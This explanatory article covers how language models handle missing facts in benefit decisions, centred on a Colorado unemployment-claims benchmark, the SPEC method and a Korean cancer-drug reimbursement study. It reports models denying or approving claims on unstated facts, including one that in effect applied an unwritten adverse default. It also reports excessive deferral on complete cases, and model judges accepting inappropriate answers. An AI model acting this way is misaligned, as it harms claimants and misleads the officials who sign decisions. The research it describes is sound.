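# Default assumptions in system prompts for automated decisions: when assuming unstated facts helps and when it hides errors

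## What is a default assumption, and why does an automated decision need one?

A default assumption is the value a decision-maker gives to a fact that nobody has established. If an official processing a claim for unemployment benefit finds nothing in the file about the claimant's health, the official may assume the claimant is fit for work, assume the claimant is unfit, or put the claim aside and ask. Officials settle such points through training and office practice, and administrative law has standing rules, called presumptions, for some of them. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now help with part of this work. How a model handles a gap in the file depends on its training and the instructions it receives.

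Cases often lack some of the facts needed to decide them. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, a Stanford study of unemployment claims in Colorado, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note that claimants often do not know which facts matter in law and that employers tend to supply labels without detail. Adjudicators, the officials who decide whether a claim meets the requirements, looked for more facts in 87 percent of claims, according to a figure the study cites.

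### From the file to a draft decision

An agency that wants a model's help with decisions has to give it three kinds of text: a system prompt, the law and the case file. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model's operator writes before any case arrives. To supply the law, a search step finds relevant passages in a store of statutes, regulations and agency manuals and passes them to the model, which then relies more on current rules and less on whatever law it learned in training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The case file contains the claimant's form, the employer's reply and interview notes. The model usually produces a proposed decision with reasons.

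Retrieving the right passage does not supply facts missing from a claimant's file. A definition of "able to work", for example, gives the model the test to apply but no information about whether the claimant can lift a box.

Among the uses on public record in 2026, Nevada's comes closest to deciding claims. In March the state was rolling out a Google tool that reviews the material from an unemployment appeal hearing, checks it against Nevada law and drafts a ruling, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A referee (the official who hears the appeal) must sign the ruling. The contract requires the rulings to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's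 director said both faults had been fixed. The second fault matters here because when a document never reaches the model, the model lacks its facts just as if nobody had written them down. The agency's own account, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), stresses that referees keep full authority over the decision.

In other states, the models have a less direct effect on the outcome. Ohio used one to rewrite its 470-page adjudication manual in plain language, which the agency estimates cut research time by about 30 percent (StateTech, *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews*, 2026). In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues tested a model that suggests follow-up topics and drafts adjudicators' questions to claimants and employers (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026).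 New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information when a claim begins.

The federal Department of Veterans Affairs may go further. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office, lists "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims among the tasks for which the department is exploring generative AI. The department's existing Automated Decision Support tool instead uses machine learning to retrieve information for human claims processors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported in November that employees have complained about an older type of automated tool, whose mistakes can delay or deny benefits.

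### What an unemployment claim has to show

Unemployment insurance in the United States pays a temporary income to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The states run it within the limits of federal law. There are many exceptions, but a claimant generally has to meet three sets of requirements, which different people check at different times.

The claimant must have earned enough during a past period of employment, called the base period. Adjudicators routinely confirm the amount.

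The reason for leaving the job is harder to establish. The claimant explains it on the claim form, and the agency notifies the employer, who may dispute the account by alleging misconduct or a resignation without good reason. If their accounts differ, the adjudicator has to ask one or both sides further questions and request documents. Magesh and colleagues found that this fact-finding can take weeks. A layoff that the employer does not dispute may need almost no fact-finding.

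Finally, the claimant must be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it. The US Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, a comparison of state laws, states that this applies to each week of benefits claimed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which the Labor Department reminded states that the rule also covers strikers. Much of the information has to come from the claimant, the only person sure to know it. The Maine Department of Labor, for example, publishes guidance for claimants on when an illness or injury makes them unable to work.

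The reason for leaving therefore concerns one past event, while ability to work comes up again every week. Federal regulations treat the two separately, and the part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) on ability and availability does not address the states' power to disqualify people over how they left a job.

After the decision, either the claimant or the employer can appeal to an administrative law judge. Quality reviewers also audit a random sample of decisions each quarter.

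### A care worker with a back injury

Suppose a care worker quits because she has injured her back, then claims benefits. She earned enough to qualify. Her employer agrees that she resigned because of the injury, and the state's rules excuse a resignation for an injury like hers. Nothing in the file shows whether she can work now.

Each fact relevant to her claim can be in one of four states. Her reason for quitting, her back, is *stated*. Afane and colleagues treat a statement of this kind as established, without asking for proof, unless another statement in the file contradicts it. They count a point as open if it decides the case and the claimant and employer contradict each other on it. The fact that her employer did not lay her off is *implied* by her resignation. Her present ability to work is neither stated nor implied, so it is an unstated fact. It becomes *presumed* if the decision-maker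 gives it a value anyway, and otherwise stays *unknown*.

Implied and presumed facts are easy to confuse because both give the decision-maker a value that nobody wrote down. Only an implied fact depends on evidence in the file, so if everything except the claimant's name were removed, the decision-maker would lose the implied value but keep the presumed one.

An unstated fact does not always matter. Had she walked out on a whim, in a state that does not excuse this, she would be ineligible whatever the condition of her back, and a model could decide the claim without knowing anything about it. The general rule, for requirements that a claimant must meet all together, is short:

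- If the file shows that any requirement fails, the claimant is ineligible.
- If the file shows that all of them hold, the claimant is eligible.
- If none fails but at least one is open, the file does not settle the claim, and the outcome depends on the default.

Her claim is of the last kind, and there are three defaults to choose from. A **presumptive default** tells the decision-maker to treat a requirement as met unless the file shows otherwise. A **deferring default** tells it to treat the unstated fact as unknown and withhold the decision until somebody establishes it. An **adverse default** tells it to treat a requirement as not met, or an accusation as true, because the file has no information about it. The three defaults give different results when applied to the care worker's ability to work.

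| Default | Output on her file | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptive | Eligible | She cannot work, and the agency later tries to recover what it paid her |
| Deferring | Inconclusive, with a question about what work she can do now | She can work, and waits for money while the agency asks |
| Adverse | Ineligible | She can work, and loses income unless she appeals and wins |

An operator can set different defaults for different facts. The Colorado study's more detailed prompt instructed models to presume that claimants were able to work, available and had earned enough, but to defer when other critical facts were missing. Some mixture like this is hard to avoid, because no file rules out every unlikely circumstance that could defeat a claim, and a model that deferred on all of them would never decide anything.

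### A prompt with no default

Many system prompts contain no instruction about missing facts. In the Colorado study, the simplest prompt was an instruction to act as an expert on the state's unemployment law and give an accurate, concise answer, with a clear determination and reasons in one paragraph. This prompt cannot be neutral on the care worker's file, because her eligibility depends on whether she can work, and that fact is missing. A model that answers either "eligible" or "ineligible" has therefore assumed the missing fact. This is gap-filling, and it happens whether or not the model's written reasons mention her ability to work. The only alternative is to withhold the decision, as a deferring default would have required.

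So one of the three defaults is always in force for a claim that the file leaves open. If the prompt doesn't specify which, the model's training determines it, and the operator can find out only by testing the model on files with known gaps. The default may differ between models, or between requirements within a single claim. In Colorado, models with the plain prompt decided most of the incomplete cases instead of withholding a decision. The request for a "clear determination" may have pushed them to do this, since "it depends on her back" does not look like one.

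### When the excuse is also a warning

The care worker's file is a problem for a presumptive default in particular. The Colorado prompt's presumption that a person is able to work applied "unless explicitly stated otherwise". Nothing in her file, from her or her employer, states that she cannot work, so a model that follows the instruction to the letter will presume that she can and find her eligible.

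Yet the file does contain a reason to doubt that she can work now. Her injury helps her meet the other requirement by excusing her resignation, but it also makes her less likely to be able to work than a claimant whose employer closed down. A more severe injury would strengthen her excuse while making it less likely that she can work. An exception that only an explicit statement can trigger gives no weight to this kind of indirect evidence.

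Reading the injury as proof that she cannot work would be just as wrong. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Able to Work* section defines ability as being physically and mentally capable of work for which the person is otherwise qualified. A care worker who can no longer lift patients might still be capable of answering telephones, and a back that was too painful in March may have healed by May. She may also have been able to work for only part of a week. Under the California Employment Development Department's *Able and Available AA 235*, a guide for adjudicators, a claimant who falls ill or gets hurt during a week can receive one-seventh of the weekly benefit for each day on which she could have worked.

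Federal regulations also allow leniency toward injured claimants, but with a condition that the prompt lacks. A state may consider someone able to work despite an illness or injury if that person has already demonstrated ability and availability since leaving the last job, with an exception for some who have refused offers of work. The care worker has demonstrated neither, so the regulation gives no ground for treating her as able despite her injury. Her file does not show that she is unable to work either, so the sensible next step is to ask what work she can do.

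### Who else will check?

Afane and colleagues instructed the models to presume ability and earnings because confirming both is standard practice in adjudication and applies across cases. Taking them out of the test kept it focused on the legal questions that differ from claim to claim. The instruction is reasonable for an experiment, but an agency should use it only if somebody actually confirms what the model has presumed.

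A presumption is *checked* if another step in the process establishes the fact in time to correct the decision. Otherwise, it is *unchecked*. The prompt's wording is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the agency's forms and the duties of its staff.

If the agency confirms every claimant's base-period wages before it pays, a wrong assumption by the model about the care worker's earnings does no lasting harm, because the agency will stop a claim with too little in wages regardless of what the model wrote.

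The assumption that she is able to work is less secure. A weekly report from the claimant can serve as the check, provided that the form asks about that week, she understands the question, and a "no" reaches someone who can stop the payment. The form and the prompt must also define ability to work in the same way, or the report will test something other than what the model assumed. Maine's guidance counts a person as unable to work if an injury prevents their normal work tasks, whereas the Illinois definition also considers other work for which the person is qualified. A care worker who can sit at a desk but cannot lift might truthfully answer "no" to a question based on Maine's guidance and "yes" to one based on the Illinois definition.

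Audits and appeals are weaker substitutes. A quarterly audit of a random sample can show how often an agency gets such claims wrong, but it will miss most of the wrong decisions. Claimants who are wrongly refused have a reason to appeal, but a claimant who is wrongly paid does not. Her former employer could also appeal, but may know nothing about the current condition of her back.

That leaves the official who signs the decision. In Nevada, reviewing the tool's work can add 10 to 30 minutes to a case, which is enough time to notice that a file contains nothing on ability to work, provided the official knows to look. But if the draft contains the sentence "the claimant is able to work", the official cannot tell from it whether the tool found evidence or followed an instruction to presume ability to work. The operator may have put the presumption in the prompt because a person would check the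 point later, while that person skips it because the draft appears to have dealt with it.

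## What happened when a default assumption was tested on unemployment claims?

In the Colorado study, published in April 2026, Afane and colleagues measured how models behave when a file is missing information. They wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law, using internal training materials for adjudicators that the state's labor department gave them. They then compared models' answers under a plain prompt with their answers under a longer prompt that set defaults.

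### The cases and the models

Some of the questions describe a claim and ask whether the claimant is eligible. They cover issues such as resignation, dismissal for misconduct and availability for work. Others are yes-or-no questions about the law itself.

The researchers created 56 percent of the questions by removing between one and four facts needed for the decision from a complete scenario, which makes "inconclusive" the correct answer. For example, if the care worker's file had originally said that she can do desk work now, deleting that sentence would produce an incomplete case with one gap. The other 44 percent of the questions include all the facts needed for a decision. The study's error analysis counts 139 incomplete cases, so about 111 were complete.

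The test included four AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 (Google) are general-purpose models, and NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers questions about documents its user uploads. All four received the same legal materials for each question.

The study reports separate scores for complete and incomplete cases. This is necessary because a program that always answered "inconclusive" would get 56 percent of the answers right.

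### Under the plain prompt, the models decided anyway

None of the four systems did as well as that imaginary program. GPT 5.2 came closest, with 54 percent correct overall, and Sonnet 4.5 got 42 percent. All four scored between 84 and 90 percent on complete cases but averaged about 15 percent on incomplete ones, so their knowledge of the law was not the main problem. GPT 5.2 withheld a decision in 30 percent of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 15 percent, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM in 8 percent.

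The number of missing facts made a difference. When four were missing, GPT 5.2 correctly answered 70 percent of the time that it could not decide. When one was missing, the file looked much more like a complete one, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM gave the correct answer only 7 percent of the time. The care worker's file is one of these harder cases because it lacks only information about her present ability to work.

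The wrong answers also differed in direction between models. Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, or 68 percent. It withheld a decision in about 11 and approved the claim or gave some other definite answer in the remaining 34 or so. Afane and colleagues point out that no incomplete case contained a disqualifying fact. The denials therefore had no basis in the files, and Sonnet 4.5 in effect applied an adverse default that nobody had written into its prompt.

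The complete cases show slight signs of the same lean toward denial. The four systems got 90 to 96 percent right when the correct answer was "ineligible", but 75 to 91 percent when it was "eligible". An accuracy score hides this lean because it counts wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equally.

### What the longer prompt told the models to do

The study summarizes its longer, "enhanced" prompt in seven sentences and gives the full version in an appendix. The summary begins with one sentence on the presumption and one on the duty to defer. A model that defers must answer "Inconclusive" and specify which facts it needs.

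The other five sentences are about thoroughness. They instruct the model to check deadlines and waiting periods, check thresholds such as how severe or frequent the misconduct was, verify each statutory requirement, apply relevant case law, and give a clear determination with citations.

Without the presumption, routine checks could have kept the model from reaching the legal questions. For example, a file about a man who resigned because his employer cut his pay might describe the pay cut in detail but omit his health and his earnings in the base period. A model that had to defer on every unstated fact would answer "inconclusive" to this and nearly every other short case description, so the test would reveal little about whether the model understands pay cuts.

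The answer key probably counts some cases as complete only because the researchers presumed facts about the claimant's health, availability and earnings. If every complete case had stated these facts, the models would not have needed permission to presume them. In the cases that relied on these presumptions, a model that asks about earnings is marked wrong even though the file doesn't state them.

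The study's rule that an uncontradicted statement counts as established also presumes honesty, and it favors whichever side replies. If the man writes that his pay fell by a third and his employer never answers, the pay cut is an established fact. This keeps the experiment manageable, but the scores do not show how well a model would recognize a claim that needs supporting documents.

### Where the instructions collide

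Read literally, the enhanced prompt contradicts itself. It requires the model to verify every statutory requirement but also to presume that the claimant is able and available to work, which are conditions of eligibility according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Guide Sheet 4*. A human reader would treat the presumption as an exception to the general rule, and a model may well do the same. But if the model sometimes flags ability to work as missing, it will lose marks on complete cases, and the published scores do not separate this mistake from others.

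The prompt's presumption also does not mention the duty to look for work. Many states include active job search in their able-and-available law, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, while others have a separate provision. A model that interprets "available" broadly would presume that the claimant is looking for work, while one that interprets it narrowly would have to defer whenever a file omits the job search. An agency that adopted this prompt would need to choose an interpretation and write it down.

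### What the enhanced prompt changed

Three of the four systems have published results under both prompts. The scores below are the fraction of answers that were correct.

| Model | Complete, plain | Complete, enhanced | Incomplete, plain | Incomplete, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

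GPT 5.2 improved the most on incomplete cases but also lost the most accuracy on complete ones. It correctly withheld about 83 more decisions than before and got about 19 fewer complete cases right. Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral tradeoff, in which a model that becomes better at noticing missing information also tends to become more reluctant to decide when nothing is missing.

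Under the new prompt, GPT 5.2 distinguished complete files from incomplete ones far better than chance. If the prompt had only made the model replace some of its decisions with "inconclusive" at random, raising the incomplete score from 0.30 to 0.90 would have required replacing six in every seven decisions. The complete score would then have dropped from 0.85 to about 0.12, but it dropped only to 0.68.

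Only Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, and the presumption may be the reason. Under the plain prompt, this model often denied claims on files with gaps, and it may have denied some complete claims because the file did not mention earnings or fitness for work. An instruction to presume both would remove that reason for denial. But the prompt with that instruction also told the model to check deadlines, thresholds and case law, and any of these checks could have corrected the same answers.

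The enhanced prompt added a presumption, a duty to defer, an explicit "Inconclusive" answer and several instructions to be thorough, so no result in the table shows the effect of the presumption alone. The plain prompt had not mentioned that "inconclusive" was an acceptable answer, and a model might have improved a good deal just from learning that it was. The study did not test the enhanced prompt with and without the presumption, which would have measured its effect.

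### SPEC makes the model write a checklist first

The researchers address the tradeoff with their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists). A model that answers in one go has to work out which facts the law needs, whether the file contains them, and what follows. SPEC divides this work between several calls to a model, each with its own instructions. The researchers call the three main ones agents. Each agent receives the output of every earlier one, and the system cannot issue a decision until all three have finished.

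1. A search step copies the relevant passages from Colorado's adjudication guides word for word. It keeps requirements with several parts together, and it draws no conclusions.
2. A planning call reads the question and writes instructions for the later stages to suit the legal provision involved.
3. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of what the statute requires, what the guide suggests considering and what past court decisions demand. It makes no judgment about the claimant.
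4. The second agent compares the checklist with the file. It may mark an item "satisfied" only if it can quote the passage that satisfies it. Otherwise the item is "unaddressed", and the agent decides whether the gap is critical, meaning that statute or case law requires the fact or that the outcome depends on it.
5. The third agent reviews this work as a supervisor would. It can reject an item marked "satisfied" if the evidence is legally too thin. It can also dismiss a gap if the missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones or would not change the outcome.
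6. If no critical gap remains, the system writes a decision. If one does, it answers "inconclusive", names the requirement that lacks support and specifies what information would settle it.

The second agent also has some rules of evidence. To judge how serious misconduct was, it needs facts about frequency, extent and intent. A legal test that compares two amounts requires actual numbers. A mention of a contract in the file does not establish that anyone broke it.

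On the care worker's file, the agent could quote the employer's statement that she resigned because of her injury and mark that requirement as satisfied, but it would find nothing to quote about her current ability to work. As the study describes them, the agents have no rule that presumes ability, so SPEC should return "inconclusive" and request details of what work she can do. The enhanced prompt, if followed exactly, would find her eligible.

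That difference is only an inference from the description. SPEC correctly approved 93 percent of the complete cases in which the claimant was eligible, so it rarely deferred over missing earnings in those cases. Either the files mention earnings, or the instructions contain a presumption that the description leaves out, or the supervising agent accepts files that omit earnings.

### Does the gain come from the checklist or from the three agents?

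SPEC scored 0.89 on both complete and incomplete cases. It also did well when the gaps were hard to see, scoring between 83 and 100 percent whether one fact was missing or four. The main version of SPEC runs on Sonnet 4.5. On its own, that model scored 0.08 on incomplete cases with the plain prompt and 0.44 with the enhanced prompt, compared with 0.89 inside SPEC. On complete cases, it scored 0.90 with the enhanced prompt and 0.89 inside SPEC, a difference of about one case.

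The researchers then ran an ablation on SPEC, removing or merging one component at a time and repeating the test.

| Version of SPEC | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fixed instructions in place of the planner's | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| One agent does all three jobs | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| No separate checklist agent | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| No separate supervisor | 0.85 | 0.70 |

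Afane and colleagues conclude that the separation into three agents is the most important feature of the design, and that the supervisor contributes most to spotting gaps. The table supports this for the full method. But a single agent doing all three jobs still scored 0.75 on incomplete cases, compared with 0.44 for the same model under the enhanced prompt. The single agent therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full method's improvement from 0.44 to 0.89. Making the model list the requirements and match each to a fact seems to matter more than how many agents do it. The single agent also did no worse than either two-agent version, and the small differences among those three could be due to chance in a sample of 139 cases.

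These versions vary who checks the facts and how the instructions are created, but not which facts a model may assume, so none of them tests the presumption.

SPEC also did not remove the differences between models. The researchers ran it on six models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3 still tended to decide too readily, and GPT 5.2 still tended to hold back. The even balance of 0.89 and 0.89 was measured with Sonnet 4.5, so an agency using SPEC with another model would have to measure the balance again.

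### More reasoning did not help by itself

The researchers tried five general techniques for getting GPT 5.2 to reason more carefully, using the enhanced prompt as the base. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Tree-of-thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning, and self-consistency has it answer repeatedly and takes the most common answer. Reflexion has the model criticize and revise its own work. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model argue the case.

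Each technique was run twice, the second time with extra instructions to look for missing information. These instructions were based on SPEC's main idea but did not use its three agents.

| Technique on GPT 5.2 | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, told to look for gaps | Incomplete, told to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced prompt only | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
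| Tree-of-thoughts | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Self-consistency | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Reflexion | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With the enhanced prompt alone, GPT 5.2 withheld a decision in 90 percent of incomplete cases. Adding chain-of-thought to the same prompt lowered the figure to 57 percent, and the other techniques had similar effects. All five also raised the score on complete cases. The extra reasoning pushed the model back toward deciding. Perhaps a longer argument gives a model more chances to argue past missing facts, or perhaps the technique's own instructions outweighed the one about deferring. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

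The extra instructions to look for gaps pushed GPT 5.2 the other way, sometimes too far. With tree-of-thoughts, it caught 96 percent of incomplete cases but got only 53 percent of complete ones right. An operator who adds a reasoning technique to a prompt with a deferring default should therefore retest the default, since the same words may now have a different effect.

### Why these scores cannot show what the presumption costs

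A presumptive default causes errors when a claimant does not meet the presumed requirement and the file omits that fact. Counting these errors requires information about the claimant that the model was not given.

The researchers wrote the scenarios in the Colorado benchmark and then removed facts from them, so the correct answer depends only on the remaining text. If they deleted a sentence saying that a claimant could not work, the correct answer would change from "ineligible" to "inconclusive". If they had presumed from the start that the claimant could work and never mentioned it, the correct answer would be "eligible". The answer key doesn't record an actual claimant who is unfit for work in either version. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model responds properly to a text, but it can't measure how many people an agency would wrongly pay by presuming that they can work.

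The questions about availability might come closest to testing the presumption. Suppose a claimant has started an evening course and the researchers have removed her class times, so the answer in the key would be "inconclusive". The enhanced prompt, however, includes an instruction to assume that she is available unless the file explicitly states otherwise. A model that followed it would approve her claim and be marked wrong. A breakdown of the enhanced scores by legal issue would show whether this happened, but the published tables combine all issues.

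*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written policies, gives an example of what a harder test would involve. Two entries in a dataset called ShARC concern whether the same person, who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing, qualifies for a benefit program. One condition is being Native American. The model receives identical text in both entries. In the first, it is expected to ask whether the person is Native American. In the second, it is expected to answer "No", because a hidden note records that the person is not.

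The audit treats this as a flaw. For ordinary scoring it is one, because a model can give different answers to the same text only by luck. But the hidden note also reveals the error a presumption can cause, since a model that presumed the condition was met would approve someone the note shows to be ineligible. With many such notes from real claims, an agency could count how often a presumption leads to the wrong result. It would have to judge the default by its results over the whole group, because no default could be right for every person with the same file.

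### Other limits of the experiment

Real files are also messier than files with a few sentences removed. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real information is often ambiguous rather than absent, that the parties contradict each other, and that people can disagree about whether a fact matters in law. They suggest testing SPEC on actual adjudication records. They also did not test how adjudicators would use it in practice, where they would ask a question, read the reply and ask again. A list of missing facts might be most useful in that kind of exchange.

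Another reason for caution is that both SPEC and the enhanced prompt could do worse on new claims. Some of SPEC's rules, such as the one about mentions of contracts, are very specific and may reflect patterns in this particular set of questions. The description of the dataset does not mention any questions set aside until the rules were final. The comparison between SPEC and the enhanced prompt is still reasonably fair, because the prompt included the same principles.

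Outsiders can check only part of the experiment. The repository contains the 250 questions with their answers, the prompt templates and the code, but not Colorado's adjudication guides, which are internal. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to substitute other legal materials, and a difference in the scores might come from those materials rather than from the model.

### If 87 percent of files were incomplete

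The benchmark has a little more than half of its cases incomplete. Afane and colleagues argue that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be even larger in practice, because adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims. It is possible to check this against their own scores. If 87 percent of cases are incomplete, the overall score is

0.87 × (score on incomplete cases) + 0.13 × (score on complete cases).

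The 87 percent figure comes from a trial by Magesh and colleagues on 200 past claims that all began as resignations, so it is a rough guide at best. The calculation also assumes that claims that prompt further questions are incomplete under the benchmark's definition.

| Method | Overall score in the study | Overall score at 87% incomplete | SPEC's lead in the study | SPEC's lead at 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
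| SPEC | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | – |
| GPT 5.2, enhanced | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3, enhanced | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Sonnet 4.5, enhanced | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.2, tree-of-thoughts, told to look for gaps | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Always "inconclusive" | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The researchers' claim holds for the models that decide too readily. SPEC's lead over Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5 grows, as does its lead over all four systems under the plain prompt. But its lead over GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt shrinks from nine points to two, and tree-of-thoughts with instructions to look for gaps moves a point ahead of SPEC. GPT 5.2 gains on SPEC because its weakness was on complete cases, and few of those remain when 87 percent of cases are incomplete.

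Neither the two-point lead nor the one-point deficit means much, because with 139 incomplete cases, SPEC's score on them could easily be five points higher or lower by chance. SPEC also needs several model calls per claim, compared with one for the enhanced prompt, and an agency might reasonably hesitate to pay for the extra calls if they gained it only two points.

The last row of the table is a better reason to distrust the overall score. When 87 percent of cases are incomplete, a program that never decides anything, and so would be worthless to an agency, scores as well as GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt and nearly as well as SPEC.

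It is more useful to count the two kinds of error separately. Out of 1,000 claims with this mix, SPEC would decide about 96 too early and get about 14 complete ones wrong. For GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt, the figures would be 87 and 42. The choice between them depends on whether 28 fewer errors on complete claims are worth nine more premature decisions. If most of GPT 5.2's errors on complete claims are needless deferrals, as the study's account of the tradeoff suggests, each one means an unnecessary question and a delay for the claimant. A premature decision could mean a wrongful denial or a payment that the agency later wants back.

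### Have newer models fixed this?

Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 all date from late 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Colorado questions on newer models. The exact scores therefore apply only to the models tested and are not a reliable way to predict how a current model will handle a claim.

Related later tests suggest that models still tend to decide when information is missing. *Commit or Abstain?*, released in October 2026, looked at missing law instead of missing facts. Models had to choose the legal holding (the court's ruling on a point of law) that supported a decision, but the options did not include the one the court had relied on. Most generative language models chose a wrong holding anyway, some in more than four out of five cases. The study also tested a cheaper kind of system,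 "System One decision models", and the most cautious of these chose a wrong holding in fewer than one in three cases.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a medical study from July, withheld facts more directly by cutting off the second half of a user's final message and checking whether models noticed. In one of the failures it shows, a model wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without acknowledging that important clinical information might be missing. Grok 4.3, a model newer than any in the Colorado study, also gave a confident answer of this kind. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure still occurs but not how often.

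The same study found a problem with having one model grade another. In a sample of 50 responses, a panel of the author and two clinicians judged 23 inappropriate. Acting as judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each accepted 16 of those 23, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 12, and Grok 4.3 accepted 10. The Colorado benchmark has a fixed answer for every question, so anyone who reruns it can mark "eligible" on an incomplete file as wrong without using another model as a judge.

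## What do models assume when the prompt says nothing, and can an instruction change it?

When the prompt gave no instruction about missing facts, the models in the Colorado study usually decided the claim anyway, and Sonnet 4.5 usually denied it. By contrast, in a 2026 study of cancer-drug reimbursement in South Korea, the models mostly approved the incomplete cases they got wrong, even though the prompt had told them what to answer when a fact was missing.

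### Cancer drugs in South Korea

South Korea has a single national health insurer, and a review agency checks hospitals' claims after treatment. If the agency finds a drug did not qualify, the hospital can lose the full cost, typically 3 to 6 million won (about $2,200 to $4,400) per treatment cycle. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether models could apply the agency's February 2026 rules for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer.

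They wrote three patient descriptions for each of 74 drug regimens, which made 222 cases. For topotecan, a cervical cancer drug, a patient whose cancer has come back and who is on her second line of treatment is eligible, while a patient on her first line is ineligible. If the description omits the line of treatment, the right answer is "undeterminable". Each incomplete case leaves out the facts needed to assess one or two conditions. The answer key follows the same rule as the care worker's claim, so a missing fact matters only if no condition has failed.

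Deleting a fact from a case sometimes left it implied. Oncology experts who checked the cases pointed out that palliative regimens are by nature for cancer that has recurred or spread, so the regimen still implied this after the explicit statement was removed. The researchers had to delete something else from those cases.

The system prompt asked the model to act as an expert reviewer and return a decision with a one-sentence reason. It also defined the three possible decisions. "Undeterminable" meant that no condition had explicitly failed but the file lacked the information to evaluate at least one. This definition is in effect a deferring default, which the plain Colorado prompt lacked.

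Six models handled the 74 incomplete cases as follows, counting each model's majority answer over three runs.

| Model | Withheld a decision (correct) | Answered "eligible" | Answered "ineligible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 37 | 4 |

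The models recognized 44.6 to 70.3 percent of the incomplete cases, compared with 86.5 to 98.6 percent of the eligible and ineligible ones. In 196 of their 235 errors, they filled in missing facts, and 188 of those 196 errors were approvals. They deferred unnecessarily in 19 of 888 answers on complete cases, so they showed far less of the excess caution that lowered GPT 5.2's accuracy in Colorado.

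The Colorado results don't show how much a model improves just from being told that "inconclusive" is an acceptable answer. In Korea, the models were given both the option and its definition but still filled 44 percent of the gaps. Older models did worse on a clinical test from August, *When Confidence Fails* (2026). When none of the listed answers was correct, GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" only 38 percent of the time, and the open-weight models chose it even less often.

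### Why approve in Korea and deny in Colorado?

Sonnet 4.6 filled 35 gaps in the Korean cases and approved the patient every time. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, had leaned against approval in Colorado. The model, the task and the prompt all changed between the two studies, so they don't show which change caused the difference.

The wording of the Korean prompt may be one cause. It reserved "ineligible" for cases in which a condition was present in the file and violated the criterion, so a model that followed this definition could not deny a patient because the file omitted a fact. "Eligible" required all conditions to be met, which a model could more easily satisfy by assuming that the unstated ones were. The prompt may have blocked the adverse default while leaving the presumptive one available.

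The files also differed in how favorable they were. Each Korean case was a short list of clinical attributes, and in the incomplete cases every listed attribute was favorable. Many of the Colorado claims involved people who had resigned or whose employers accused them of misconduct. A model that fills gaps with whatever fits the rest of the file would tend to approve the incomplete Korean cases and deny those Colorado claims. This explanation is a guess, but an agency could test it by removing the same fact from a favorable file and an unfavorable one.

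Whatever the cause, a lean toward approval or denial that an agency has measured in one program is a poor guide to another. The errors also harm different parties. Unfounded approvals in Korea would leave hospitals with the bill, while the unfounded denials in Colorado would have deprived claimants of income.

### An instruction that worked

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) reports a small experiment in which an instruction worked much better. Models received a three-part question and reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. In one scenario, a person moving to Britain asks whether they must pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the material covers the first and third points but omits what the payment buys, so it does not support the tempting conclusion that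 care is free for everyone.

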